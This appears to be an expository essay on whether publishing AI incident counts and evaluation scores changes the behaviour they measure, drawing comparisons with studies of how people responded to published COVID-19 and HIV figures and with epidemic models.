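# Does publishing AI incident and evaluation statistics change the behaviour they measure? A comparison with epidemic case counts

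## What does it mean for a published number to change what it measures?

Publishing a count, rate or score sometimes changes the events or abilities it describes. When a city's health office announces that infections have doubled in a week, some residents cancel dinners and work from home, and fewer people catch the disease the week after. When a consumer group publishes the share of invoices that a company's software misreads, the company may assign engineers to fix the fault, and the share is lower the next year. In both cases, the later number differs from what it would have been if nobody had published the earlier one.

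Publishing statistics about artificial intelligence (AI) may change the behaviour they measure. This could happen with counts of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and with evaluation scores, which are the results of tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Regulators, buyers and journalists read both as measurements, but if publication changes conduct, the difference between last year's figure and this year's is partly an effect of publishing last year's. Epidemics are a useful comparison because researchers could compare published case counts with daily records of how people behaved.

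Publishing a count of last week's infections can affect later infections but not last week's, though it can change last week's record if a reader reports a case late. A forecast can affect the event it predicts, because readers can still bring that event about or prevent it. The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, considered this peculiar to human affairs and pointed out that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit.

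### The response function

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the branch of machine learning theory that studies predictions which change the data they predict. They begin with a simple piece of notation from the economics of the 1950s. Let p stand for the number that someone publishes and y for the later outcome. The response function is the rule

y = R(p)

that gives the outcome for each number one might publish. The slope of this rule is the feedback strength: how much the outcome moves when the published number moves by one unit. If the slope is zero, the number only describes.

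Suppose a health office forecasts next week's infections in a town where y = 1,000 − 0.25p, with p the published forecast and y the number of people who fall ill. In this toy case, publishing no forecast has the same effect as publishing a forecast of zero, so 1,000 people fall ill. If the office correctly calculates that figure and announces it, people stay in and 750 fall ill. Each additional 100 infections in the forecast reduces the actual number by 25, so the feedback strength is −0.25.

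The announcement of 1,000 is self-defeating because publication pushed the outcome away from the published number. Publication can also be self-fulfilling, pushing the outcome towards the published number. Suppose 20 depositors would ordinarily close their accounts at a bank this week, but a report that p depositors are about to do so changes the number to y = 20 + 0.8p. A false report that 100 people are about to close their accounts then leads 100 people to close them. Similarly, when a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road has the opposite effect, because the prediction sends drivers onto that road.

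*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains why the response can go in opposite directions in different places by distinguishing two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid the road they think everyone is taking, and this tends to make expectations defeat themselves. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and this tends to make expectations come true. One announcement can reach both types, and the slope then reflects the mixture.

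The response function describes how the same town in the same week would respond to different announcements. Nobody can observe more than one of these responses, because the office publishes only one number each week. Weeks with high published counts also differ from weeks with low ones in other ways. For example, more people have a sick neighbour, and the government may have closed the schools. A plot of infections against the previous week's published count therefore does not show the feedback strength, even if the points fit a line closely.

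### From an event to a later outcome

A published number has an effect only through a chain of steps, as in this hypothetical case. A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug (the event). The patient's doctor notices and files a report with a public database (the record). The database's staff include the case in a quarterly total and publish it (the published number). A purchasing manager at a hospital reads the total and thinks worse of the product (the changed belief). The manager threatens to cancel the contract, and the developer adds a check on dosages (the changed acts). The outcome changes if fewer patients then receive wrong doses.

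Any step between a harmful event and a change in behaviour can fail. Many harmful events are never recorded, and many totals are in documents that nobody opens. A reader who already expected the number learns nothing from it, even if it is alarming. A manager may believe the worst about a system but be bound by a contract for two more years. A developer may respond by adding a warning message that users click past.

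The effect of publishing a number shrinks at each step between publication and behaviour, even when no step fails completely, because only some of the people who reach one step go on to the next. Suppose one in five residents of a town sees a case count, half of those revise their view of the danger, and half of those act on it. Then 5% of the town has changed its behaviour. If each of these people halves their contacts, the town's contacts fall by about 2.5%.

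The number of people who read a statistic can be a poor guide to its effect. In an epidemic, each reader controls only their own movements, so case counts need a large audience to have a large effect. An AI developer may control every copy of its system, in which case a single software change reaches all its users. An incident count that almost no member of the public has seen could therefore still have a strong effect if the right engineer or executive reads it. Whether it does will depend on what that reader already knew. A company with good internal logs learns little about its own product from a public total, but it may learn that its customers and regulators now know too, and that can lead it to act.

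### Three effects on a published series

When a statistical series changes after publication, the cause may be a change in behaviour, in record-keeping or in how well a system does on one test.

A conduct effect is a change that publication causes in what people, companies or AI systems do. For example, a firm that runs delivery robots might see its collision rate in the newspaper, lower the robots' top speed and have fewer collisions.

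A reporting effect occurs when publishing a number changes how many events people notice and record without changing the behaviour itself. For example, if a television programme mentions a database's total of chatbot mishaps, viewers who had never heard of the database might send in their own stories. The total could then double even though the chatbots and their users behave as they did before.

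A score effect occurs when publication changes performance on a particular test without a matching change in the ability or behaviour the test is meant to measure. For example, a developer whose model came last on a published arithmetic test trains the next model on thousands of questions in the same format. The new model scores 85%, up from 60%, but does no better than the old one on arithmetic problems in any other format.

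The distinction matters because a change in reporting can hide a change in the number of incidents, or look like one. Imagine 100 incidents a year, of which half are reported, so the published count is 50. Publication shames companies into better practice, and incidents fall to 80. It also makes the public more alert, and the share reported rises to 62.5%. The published count is again 50, and a reader would conclude that publication had no effect. Now suppose instead that companies change only how much they disclose, and the share reported drops from 50% to 40%. The count falls from 50 to 40, which looks like a one-fifth improvement in safety, although there are still 100 incidents.

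Counts also depend on exposure, which is the amount of use, such as miles driven. Dividing a count by exposure gives a rate. If a fleet of driverless cars has 30 crashes over one million miles one year and 40 crashes over two million miles the next, its crash count has risen but its crash rate has fallen by a third. Publication can change exposure too. If bad figures frighten away half of a product's users, its incidents may halve even though each use is as dangerous as before. This is a real conduct effect, but it comes from customers changing their behaviour rather than from the company making the product safer.

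### Forecasts that undo or fulfil themselves

The worry is about a century old. In the 1920s many economists hoped that new statistical methods would let them forecast the economy. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that this was impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument, any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that influenced the outcome it predicted. Morgenstern used the example of Sherlock Holmes trying to escape Moriarty by train. If Holmes rides to Dover, Moriarty will catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, which makes Dover attractive again, and the reasoning goes on without end.

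Merton took up the opposite case, in which the prediction succeeds. His example is an imaginary bank that is sound until a rumour of insolvency reaches its depositors in 1932. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens others, and the bank fails. The prediction was false when first made, but the depositors' reaction made it true. Merton noted that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. A good forecasting record therefore does not show that the forecasts described the world correctly when they were made.

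Merton wrote mainly about racial discrimination in the United States, and one of his examples involves a statistic. White Americans who believed that black Americans were inferior made sure that black schools received little money, then cited the low proportion of black college graduates as proof. The figure could be accurate and still be a product of the belief it seemed to support. Merton mentioned self-defeating prophecies in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy", and set them aside. Other scholars have since rediscovered or renamed his idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy, according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009); the philosopher Karl Popper called it the "Oedipus effect".

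A forecast that changes the outcome can still be correct, and neither Morgenstern nor Merton had shown otherwise. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), distinguishes a private prediction, which is unpublished and has no effect on events, from a public one, which can change events and must account for that change to be correct. In the toy town above, the correct private prediction is 1,000 and the correct public prediction is 800, because 1,000 − 0.25 × 800 = 800. Grunberg and Modigliani used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a correct public prediction exists whenever the response function is continuous and bounded. Herbert Simon reached a similar result for election forecasts in the same year.

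A correct number can exist without anyone being able to find it. As Palacio-Vera objects, the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how much people will believe the announcement. If half the town ignores the health office, the slope is −0.125 instead of −0.25. The correct public prediction is then about 889, and an office that announces 800 will be wrong.

A newer result partly answers this objection but raises another. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make accurate public predictions from observed outcomes, without knowing the response function beforehand and even if that function has sudden jumps. It also shows that these predictions are often undesirable. If the health office announces 800 cases, 800 people fall ill and the forecast is exactly right. If it announces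 1,000, 750 people fall ill, so the forecast is wrong by 250 but there are 50 fewer cases. Most health offices would prefer the second result, at least until residents notice that the forecasts are always too high and stop listening.

Economists in the 1950s considered a single central forecast that everybody reads. Machine learning researchers more often study predictions about individuals, such as a bank's estimate of whether a particular applicant will default. Incident counts and evaluation scores resemble the central forecast, because every reader sees the same figure.

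### Goodhart's law

The effects of publication overlap with Goodhart's law but are distinct from it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. He had seen this happen at the Bank, which had found a stable relation linking the amount of money people hold to incomes and interest rates, and had used it to argue for lifting direct controls on lending. The relation broke down within a couple of years. The anthropologist Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, an essay on the auditing of British universities, gave the law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

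Goodhart's law in this form is about a measure that stops tracking what it measures. When a rising case count keeps people at home, the count falls because infections fall, so it is as good a measure as it was before. A published number can also change what it measures without anyone trying to influence the number. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the example of a navigation service. If enough drivers follow the route listed as the fastest, the route jams, though none of them was trying to manipulate the prediction. Goodhart's law can also operate without publication, since employees can game a sales target that nobody outside the firm has seen.

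The score effect fits both ideas. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists several ways in which scores on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, stop reflecting ability. Developers train on public data that includes the test questions, report results selectively, or tune a system to the preferences of the people who rate it. All of these can raise the score without improving the ability the test was meant to measure. A reporting effect can also fit Goodhart's law, when a company under pressure to lower its incident count stops recording incidents. But a measure can stay accurate after it becomes a target. The company that fixes its invoice software after a consumer group publishes its error rate has treated that rate as a target, and the rate is still a good measure of its errors.

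## Did people respond to published case counts, or to the disease and the rules around it?

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans cut their visits to shops, restaurants and other businesses by more than half. Many states and counties had ordered businesses to close, people were falling ill nearby, and news outlets reported the latest case and death counts every day. Only a response to the counts would be an effect of publication, and most studies of behaviour in epidemics cannot separate it from responses to the disease and the rules. A few nearly can, because they compare people who faced much the same disease and rules but saw different figures.

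### How much people changed without an order

In *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used mobile phone records to count customers' visits to more than 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries. They estimated the effect of closure orders by comparing businesses in the same commuting zone but on opposite sides of a county or state border, where different rules applied. Two hairdressers a few miles apart have similar customers, who read the same news and are similarly afraid of the virus. If only one county orders hairdressers to close, the difference in visits is mostly the effect of the order.

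Overall traffic fell by 60 percentage points, and the orders explained only 7 of them. Visits began to fall before the orders came into force, and they depended strongly on how many deaths the county had reported. Customers also moved from crowded stores to quieter ones in the same industry, which no order required. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered modestly, by about as much as the orders had reduced them.

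The border comparison removes the effect of anything the two sides shared, which was nearly everything except the order. They shared both the virus and the published counts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the other 53 points was due to the counts.

The link with reported deaths also does not show whether people responded to the published number or to the disease itself, because a county that reports more deaths usually has more deaths. To isolate the effect of the published number, researchers would want to compare two places with the same number of deaths but different published totals.

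### A slow response, and a response to friends

The same difficulty affects estimates of how fast people react. *Identifying delayed human response to external risks* (2025), a study of US counties from October 2020 to July 2021, uses a regression to predict each week's mobility from deaths and mobility in earlier weeks. It then rewrites the result so that mobility depends only on past deaths, which shows how the response spreads over time. A lasting rise of one standard deviation in weekly deaths per 100,000 people (on a log scale) was associated with an eventual fall of 0.46 standard deviations in mobility.

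The average delay was 3.2 weeks nationally and between 2 and 18 weeks in individual states. The national response was strongest at first and then weakened. With a curve of that shape, roughly a quarter of the eventual change happens within a week and 90% within about seven weeks. Anyone who looked for an effect only in the week after a count was published would therefore miss most of it. But the estimate combines every reason people had to move around less when deaths rose.

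One of those reasons is illness among people they know. Epidemiologists call a response to such illness "local awareness" and a response to public information, such as national case counts, "global awareness". Ódor and Karsai (2025), in *Epidemic-induced local awareness behavior inferred from surveys and genetic sequence data*, drew on a telephone survey of 9,000 people in Hungary, 1,000 in each of nine months. Interviewers asked how willing people would be to take stricter precautions if more of their close contacts caught COVID-19. Willingness held steady through the Delta wave, dropped during the first Omicron wave and recovered soon after. Mask wearing did not change over the same months, and social distancing fell without recovering. Ódor and Karsai interpret the temporary drop in willingness as a kind of fatigue, although their survey could not show what caused it.

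They then looked for signs of the same behaviour in a database of more than 16 million virus genomes. They grouped identical genomes and searched for sudden jumps in a group's size, which suggest that one person or gathering had infected many people. If people around those infected then took care, the group should stop growing. In simulated epidemics, this pattern appeared only when people reacted to infections among their own contacts, not when they reacted to the total number of infections. In the United Kingdom, the pattern weakened during the first Omicron wave, as willingness had in Hungary.

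The genetic method cannot distinguish people who chose to be careful from people whom contact tracers had told to isolate. Even so, it is evidence that people responded, to varying degrees, to cases around them. A correlation between published counts and behaviour would include this response as well as any response to the counts themselves.

### Two death counts for one epidemic

In *Information and behavioral responses during a pandemic*, Gutierrez, Rubli and Tavares (2020) kept the epidemic the same and changed only the figures. COVID-19 deaths in Mexico entered the official data after a delay, so a chart can show deaths by the date they happened or by the date officials reported them. The two charts can give quite different impressions.

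Suppose that 100 people die in a city every day, and that officials have registered 10% of deaths after one day, half after a week and all of them after a month. A chart by date of death shows 100 deaths for the day one month ago, 50 for the day one week ago and 10 for yesterday. The epidemic seems to be ending, although the number of deaths per day has not changed. A chart by date of report shows a steady 100 a day, which is correct here but would always be behind if deaths were rising.

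In an online survey, Gutierrez and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to see information that either accounted for the delays or ignored them. Those who saw the information that ignored the delays thought the risk of contagion was lower and were less inclined to comply with social distancing. Because the assignment was random, the disease, the rules and sick friends cannot explain the difference.

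Of the COVID-19 studies discussed here, this one best isolates the effect of the figures themselves, but it measures what people said they would do. *Information and Behavioral Responses during a Pandemic* then adds this response to a model of the epidemic, in which reporting delays make people react later and worsen the outbreak. *Heterogeneous risk tolerance, in-groups, and epidemic waves* finds only a small effect in a separate simulation, where lengthening the delay from one day to a week raises a person's average risk of infection from 50% to 54%.

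### Where the cases were in Seoul

South Korea published details of where individual patients had been, as well as case totals. On 30 January 2020, residents of Jungnang, a district of Seoul, received a text message about a man born in 1987 who had tested positive. It listed where he had been over the previous week, including supermarkets, a hair salon and a wedding shop, and named many of the businesses. Similar messages followed about other patients, and websites and phone apps collected them.

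Argente, Hsieh and Lee (2022), in *The Cost of Privacy*, estimated the effect of these disclosures using the largest mobile phone company's daily records of movement between Seoul's 25 districts. The number of people coming into an average district from elsewhere in the city fell by about 10% in March and April 2020, then recovered by the end of May. At the peak in early March, some districts had lost more than 20% of these visitors and others only 5%.

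To see whether disclosure explained the differences, Argente and colleagues related the flow into each district to two figures from the previous two weeks: the number of its residents who had tested positive and the number of places there that patients had visited. They also controlled for the date, which removes the effect of anything that applied equally to the whole city on a given day, such as national news or school closures.

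In March an average district had about nine cases over two weeks, in a city of more than nine million people, so few commuters can have known a patient personally. Someone who avoided a district because of its cases had probably learned of them from the messages or from news based on them. But the flow of commuters into a district could also have fallen for other reasons, such as an office closing after an outbreak.

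The response to each additional case was small. Doubling a district's recent cases reduced weekday travel there by about 0.6% among people under 60 and 0.7% among older people. The estimate for the younger group is less than two standard errors from zero, so it could be due to chance. By the same estimates, a district that went from one case and one visit by a patient to nine cases and forty visits, roughly the March average, would lose about 4% of its younger weekday visitors, less than half of the 10% fall. The rest could include a response to citywide case counts, but this method cannot separate that from the effects of school closures or general alarm.

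Argente and colleagues then put the estimated response into a simulation in which people catch the virus in the districts they travel to. Over two simulated years, Seoul had about 841,000 detected cases and 20,700 deaths without local disclosure, and 781,000 and 18,700 with it. In the simulation, disclosure prevented about 60,000 cases (7%) and 2,000 deaths (10%). Deaths fell by a larger share because people over 60, who are more likely to die of the disease, changed their travel more.

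Those 60,000 avoided cases come from a simulation that assumed two years without a vaccine and left out later measures such as closing nightclubs and banning large gatherings. The city itself had detected only 861 cases by the end of May 2020. The result also depends heavily on how contagious the virus is. If transmission is 20% lower than Argente and colleagues assumed, disclosure prevents 28% of cases, and if it is 20% higher, disclosure prevents only 5%. Disclosure prevents more cases when there is more testing, because people have more reported cases to react to. With 80% of infections undetected instead of 90%, it prevents 14% of cases.

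Even in the main simulation, disclosure did not stop the epidemic. It would have had to change travel about ten times as much to bring the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, below one immediately. But a lockdown that led to the same number of cases did almost four times as much economic damage in the model as disclosure did, because it kept people at home regardless of where the cases were or how much they lost by staying in.

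### HIV rates on a blackboard in Kenya

The best evidence that risk figures can change people's behaviour, and not only their intentions, comes from an experiment in 328 primary schools in western Kenya. In *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information*, Dupas (2011) compared two ways of teaching pupils about HIV by assigning schools to them at random.

In half of the schools, teachers received training in the official curriculum, which recommended abstinence until marriage and treated all sex outside marriage as equally risky. In 71 schools, including some with the teacher training, a visitor from a charity spoke to the final-year class for 40 minutes. The pupils were about 15 on average. The visitor showed a ten-minute film about older men who offer girls money and gifts, led a discussion, and wrote the HIV rates by age and sex in Kisumu, a nearby city, on the blackboard. The rate among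 males was 4% at ages 15 to 19, 13% at 20 to 24, 28% at 25 to 29 and 32% at 30 to 39. Before the talk, only 29% of the girls knew that older men were more likely than teenage boys to have HIV.

Dupas used pregnancies as a sign of unprotected sex, rather than relying on pupils' own reports. The share of girls who had become pregnant or had a child within about a year was 5.4% in schools without the talk and 1.5 percentage points (28%) lower in schools with it. Pregnancies by men more than five years older fell by about 62% (confidence interval 29% to 92%), while pregnancies by partners closer in age hardly changed. The teacher training led to more teaching about HIV and better scores on knowledge tests, but had no effect on pregnancies.

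Pupils in both programmes learned that HIV was a danger, but only the talk told girls which partners were more likely to have it. In a later survey of pupils who had gone on to secondary school, girls who had heard the talk were more likely to report having a regular partner and using a condom, and less likely to report having a much older partner. They seem to have switched to safer relationships rather than given them up, much as American customers switched to quieter stores. These answers are weaker evidence than the pregnancy data, since pupils who remembered the charity's visit may have been more willing to answer frankly.

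There were also tentative signs that some of the risk moved to girls in the year below, who had not heard the talk. Dupas suggests that older men may have approached these younger girls after the girls who heard the talk turned them down. If so, measuring the effect only on pupils who heard the talk would overstate the benefit to the whole school.

The experiment does not show how much the numbers contributed by themselves, because no class saw the film without the table of rates, and the film also warned against older men. Dupas argues that a general increase in fear could have reduced pregnancies, but could not explain why girls moved towards younger partners. This is good evidence that beliefs about relative risk mattered, but the film could also have changed those beliefs. The setting was also unusually favourable, because every pupil in the room saw the figures and heard someone explain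 them.

### Weak responses and missing ones

In March and April 2020, Falco and Zaccagni (2021), in *Promoting social distancing in a pandemic*, sent randomly chosen residents of Denmark different versions of a reminder to stay at home, and later asked whether they had done so. The reminders contained no case counts. Those that stressed the danger to the reader or the reader's family raised the share of people who intended to stay at home the next day by about 46%. These reminders raised the share who reported staying at home by only 15% to 20%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

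The gap between intentions and actions is less clear than these percentages suggest, because they start from different baselines. Without a reminder, 9.5% of people intended to stay at home and 14.6% actually did. The reminder about the reader's own health raised intentions by 4.4 percentage points and actions by 2.9. The margin of error around the 2.9 runs from about −1 to +7, so actions may have changed as much as intentions, or not at all. Of the people who planned to stay at home, 42% went out anyway, which is better evidence of a gap. This is a reason for caution about the Mexican experiment, which measured only intentions.

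Sometimes information does not change what people believe, let alone what they do. Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues (2026), in *COVID-19 risk perceptions after the end of the public health emergency*, asked 5,000 people in Japan in August 2023 how likely they were to catch the disease in the next month. Four groups each read a different news item. Three were warnings, from a clinic, a hospital and a government adviser, and one was a reassuring statement from a minister. A fifth group read none. The items changed average perceived risk by between −0.6 and +0.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

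In April 2023, a similar experiment by several of the same researchers had found that one pessimistic news item about a coming wave had a large effect. Infections were low in April and near the peak of a wave in August, so people reacted more to the news when there was less disease. The government ended the emergency between the two experiments. Chiba and colleagues think this may have made people less responsive, though they note that the April item was also more alarming.

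The news items did not give infection rates, but before first estimating their own risk, everyone in the main August survey read that the actual monthly risk had been 2.77% in July 2022, when the virus was spreading fast, and 0.83% that October. Even after reading these official rates, nearly 39% put their own risk over the following month at 5% or more, while the actual risk was about 2.7%.

Research on HIV in Africa shows how data can hide a real response to a disease. In a simple comparison across 14 countries, areas with more HIV have, if anything, more risky sexual behaviour, which could suggest that people ignored the epidemic. But risky behaviour also spreads HIV, so areas with more of one tend to have more of the other. Oster (2012), in *HIV and sexual behavior change*, dealt with this by using each area's distance from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the virus originated.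 HIV generally took longer to reach places further away, so they tended to have less of it for reasons unrelated to their residents' behaviour.

With this method, the relationship reversed. Doubling the HIV rate reduced the share of married people with more than one partner by 20%, but Oster found no significant change among unmarried people. The method assumes that distance affects behaviour only through HIV. In support of this, Oster found that distance was unrelated to premarital sex, education or wealth before the epidemic.

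These results measure a response to HIV itself, whether or not people had read statistics about it. Oster also found that people did not respond more in areas where more of them knew that condoms or having a single partner reduced the risk. This fits the Kenyan result for the official curriculum, where pupils learned more about HIV but pregnancies did not fall. Neither finding shows how people would respond to local HIV rates, because Oster measured knowledge of how to avoid infection, not of how common it was.

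### What made a number effective

No study varied the features of a published number one at a time, so any account of what works rests on comparing different diseases, countries and kinds of behaviour. The figures with the clearest effect on behaviour helped people choose between options they already had. Seoul's messages distinguished between districts, and the Kenyan table between groups of partners. An average can't help people choose in this way. For example, teachers trained in the official Kenyan curriculum had learned that about 12% of people in the region had HIV, but a girl could not use that figure to decide whom to avoid.

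Local figures are useful for the same reason. Dupas cites a study in Bangladesh in which households became more likely to switch wells after learning that their own well contained unsafe levels of arsenic. They could not have used a national average for arsenic to decide whether to switch.

A figure needs to be more recent when the thing it measures changes quickly. In Mexico, a delay in counting deaths made a dangerous period look safer. The HIV rates on the Kenyan blackboards dated from 1997, seven years before the talks, but they were still useful because older men remained more likely than teenage boys to have HIV, even if the exact percentages had changed.

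People also need something to gain from acting. Oster compares a man who expects to live another 11 years with one who expects to live another 50. HIV kills about ten years after infection, so it would shorten the first man's life by one year and the second's by forty. Consistent with this, Oster found larger changes in behaviour where fewer people died of other causes, such as malaria. In Denmark, the reminder about risks to the family raised the share of people in poor health who stayed at home by more than 80%, but only about 600 respondents were in poor health and this was one of many comparisons.

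Even very personal information can have little effect when acting on it mainly helps someone else. Oster describes an experiment by the economist Rebecca Thornton in which people who learned that they had HIV bought only about one more condom each than they otherwise would have.

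## What does the response do to the epidemic and to forecasts of it?

Researchers have measured mostly modest responses to published figures. A modest response can still matter in an epidemic, because each avoided infection also prevents the infections it would have caused. Mathematical models can estimate how much it matters, and they help explain why epidemics are hard to forecast when people react to them.

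### A plateau instead of a peak

The standard epidemic model divides a population into four groups: the susceptible, the infected who are not yet infectious, the infectious, and those who have recovered or died. Infectious people meet others at a constant rate and infect some of the susceptible ones. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people each case infects before anyone is immune. If R₀ is 3, one case leads to three, then nine, then 27. Growth slows only as people become immune. Once two thirds of the population have caught the disease, two of the three people each case would have infected are already immune, so each case leads to just one more. Infections peak at about that point and then decline.

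Nobody in this model reacts to the epidemic. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, assumed instead that people reduce their contacts when the death rate is high and resume them when it is low. They divided the rate of transmission by

1 + (d/d_c)^k

where d is the current number of deaths per day and d_c is the number at which people halve their contacts. The exponent k sets how sharply people respond. When deaths are at half of d_c, people with k = 1 have already cut their contacts by a third, while people with k = 4 have cut them by only 6%. When deaths are at twice d_c, the cuts are 67% and 94%.

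The death rate stops changing when each infected person infects exactly one other. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so each infected person infects R₀ / (1 + (d/d_c)^k) others. Setting this equal to 1 gives (d/d_c)^k = R₀ − 1, and therefore

d = d_c × (R₀ − 1)^(1/k).

Weitz and colleagues simulated a population of ten million with R₀ = 3, d_c = 50 deaths a day and a disease that kills 1% of the people it infects. With k = 2, deaths settle at about 71 a day (50 × √2). People go out more when deaths fall below that level and less when deaths rise above it, which pushes deaths back towards it. Without a response, the same disease would kill more than 3,000 people a day at its peak.

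The plateau can last a long time. At 71 deaths a day, about 7,100 people catch the disease daily, so after 100 days only 7% of the population has had it. Nearly everyone else is still susceptible, and deaths would rise sharply if people stopped being careful.

With k = 1 the plateau is 100 deaths a day instead of 71, because people who respond more gradually need to see more deaths before they cut their contacts by the necessary two thirds. Doubling d_c doubles the plateau, to 141 when k = 2, while doubling R₀ to 6 raises it only to 112. The level at which deaths settle therefore depends at least as much on how many deaths people will tolerate as on how contagious the disease is.

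People in the model respond to the true death rate. In a real population of ten million, few residents would know any of the 71 people who died on a given day, so most would rely on published figures. If the official count included only half of all deaths, people would adjust their behaviour until the published figure was 71 deaths a day, when the true figure would be 141. Weitz and colleagues mention that underreporting could cause bias, and their formula shows that the bias could be large.

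### Delay, memory and fatigue

Today's deaths result from infections that happened weeks ago. Suppose infections double every five days and each death enters the count 20 days after infection. On the day the count first reaches 50 deaths a day, infections have already doubled four more times. Even if everyone stayed at home from then on, daily deaths would keep rising for 20 days, to 800.

Because of the same delay, deaths stay high for weeks after infections have fallen, so people stay at home longer than they need to. They go out again once deaths are low, and infections can then grow for weeks before the death count rises. This causes a series of waves around the plateau. When Weitz and colleagues added to their model a hospital stay before each death and varied its average length from 7 to 28 days, longer stays produced larger waves. Slow publication would add to the delay, as late registration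 of deaths did in Mexico.

Waves can also arise when people see current infections without delay. *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* (Manrubia and Zanette, 2022) simulates people who take fewer risks as infections rise and regain some confidence after every risk that does not lead to infection. One simulation produced three waves, and another, in which confidence returned four times as fast, produced nine. As the number of waves grew, the average reproduction number over the epidemic approached 1, its value when infections plateau. Behaviour in this model still lags behind the disease because caution builds up from past infections.

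Weitz and colleagues found that daily deaths no longer hold steady if people also remember earlier deaths. They added a second term, (D/D_c)^k, to the number that divides transmission, where D is the total number of deaths so far and D_c is a critical total. Total deaths never fall, so people who respond to them become steadily more careful. With R₀ = 3, k = 2, d_c = 50 and D_c = 5,000, the balance point falls from 71 deaths a day to 50 once 5,000 people have died, and reaches zero at about 7,100 total deaths. Only about 7% of the population would have had the disease by then, so it could return if people forgot.

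To test their model's predictions, Weitz and colleagues examined the 17 US states where daily deaths, after smoothing, had peaked above ten by 7 June 2020. Deaths in many of these states fell more slowly than they had risen, as predicted. An influential early forecast by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation had assumed that deaths would fall as fast as they rose.

The behaviour data matched the simple model less well. If people respond to deaths, they should keep reducing their movements until deaths peak. But in most of the 17 states, Google's mobility data show that people began moving around more before the peak. Washington followed the predicted pattern, and New York came close.

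People may have grown tired of staying at home, so Weitz and colleagues added fatigue to the model by letting mobility return to normal as deaths accumulated. With this change alone, the simulated epidemic continued until most people were immune. When they also assumed that people made each contact safer, for example by wearing masks, the model reproduced the pattern in nearly all the states, where mobility reached its lowest point, deaths peaked soon afterwards and then fell while people went out more.

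This makes fatigue a possible explanation, but not the only one. Infections peak before deaths do, so people who followed case counts rather than death counts might have gone out again before deaths peaked. The strength of the response probably also changed over time. *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling*, a dissertation at Virginia Tech, found that people's sensitivity to epidemic figures varied with total deaths, vaccination, signs of fatigue and the levels people had become used to. A value of d_c estimated in April might therefore be wrong by July.

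### How small changes multiply

If people cut transmission by 10% and keep it there, the next generation of infections is 90% of what it would have been. The people in that generation also infect 10% fewer others, so the generation after that is 81%. After six generations, new infections are 0.9^6, or 53%, of the number expected without the change. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, a generation lasts about eight days, so this takes about seven weeks.

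Even a response too small for most studies to detect can matter. In the earlier example, a case count reduced contacts in a town by only 2.5%. If transmission fell by the same percentage, the sixth generation of infections would be 14% smaller.

Infections multiply in this way because each one can cause others, whereas most AI incidents do not cause further incidents. If a chatbot gives one patient the wrong dose, that error does not usually lead to wrong doses for three more patients. A 10% cut in the rate of such errors therefore leaves 90% of them, however long the cut lasts.

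The figure of 53% also depends on people not relaxing as infections fall. On the plateau they do relax, so the response that limits the epidemic also offsets part of the benefit of other precautions. If masks permanently reduced transmission by 10%, R₀ would fall from 3 to 2.7 and the plateau from 71 deaths a day to 65. Deaths would fall by only 8%, because people would respond to the lower death rate by seeing more of each other.

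### Forecasts that people act on

A forecast lets people react to infections that have not happened yet. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (Record and Pershing, 2020) simulated this with a simplified version of the standard epidemic model. In some simulations, people reduced their contacts as current infections rose. In others, they reacted to a forecast of how high infections would eventually go. The forecaster updated the forecast continually but always assumed that people would not change their behaviour any further.

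In Record and Pershing's simulation, when people reacted quickly, responding to current infections lowered the epidemic's peak by about 8%, and responding to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. At the start of an epidemic there are few infections, but the forecast peak is already high, so people who follow the forecast start acting sooner. When people reacted so slowly that responding to current infections made almost no difference, responding to the forecast still gave most of its benefit. The percentages depend on the values Record and Pershing chose, but responding to the forecast lowered the peak more across the range they tried.

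Record and Pershing then made the forecast wrong on purpose, multiplying it by factors from 0.4 to 1.6. Forecasts that were too high lowered the peak more than accurate ones did, if people reacted fast enough. Forecasts that were too low led to a higher peak than accurate ones, but still a lower peak than no response. These results follow from the assumption that a higher forecast always leads to fewer contacts, even if earlier forecasts were too high. They conclude that accuracy is only part of a forecast's performance, but recognise the ethical problem of publishing a forecast that is worse than the evidence supports.

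### Report 9

The best-known pandemic model that may have changed the pandemic is Report 9, which Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. Report 9 projected about 500,000 deaths in the United Kingdom if nobody tried to stop the virus. It also projected that even with moderate restrictions, patients would need far more intensive care beds than the country had.

van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, examined its influence on scientific advice, on government policy and on individuals. They call the first two "well-documented" and the third "more speculative".

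There is strong evidence that the report affected policy. The government abandoned its previous strategy immediately after the report came out and adopted almost all of the measures it recommended within days. Record and Pershing point out that signs of the epidemic were widespread by then, so the report was probably not the only reason.

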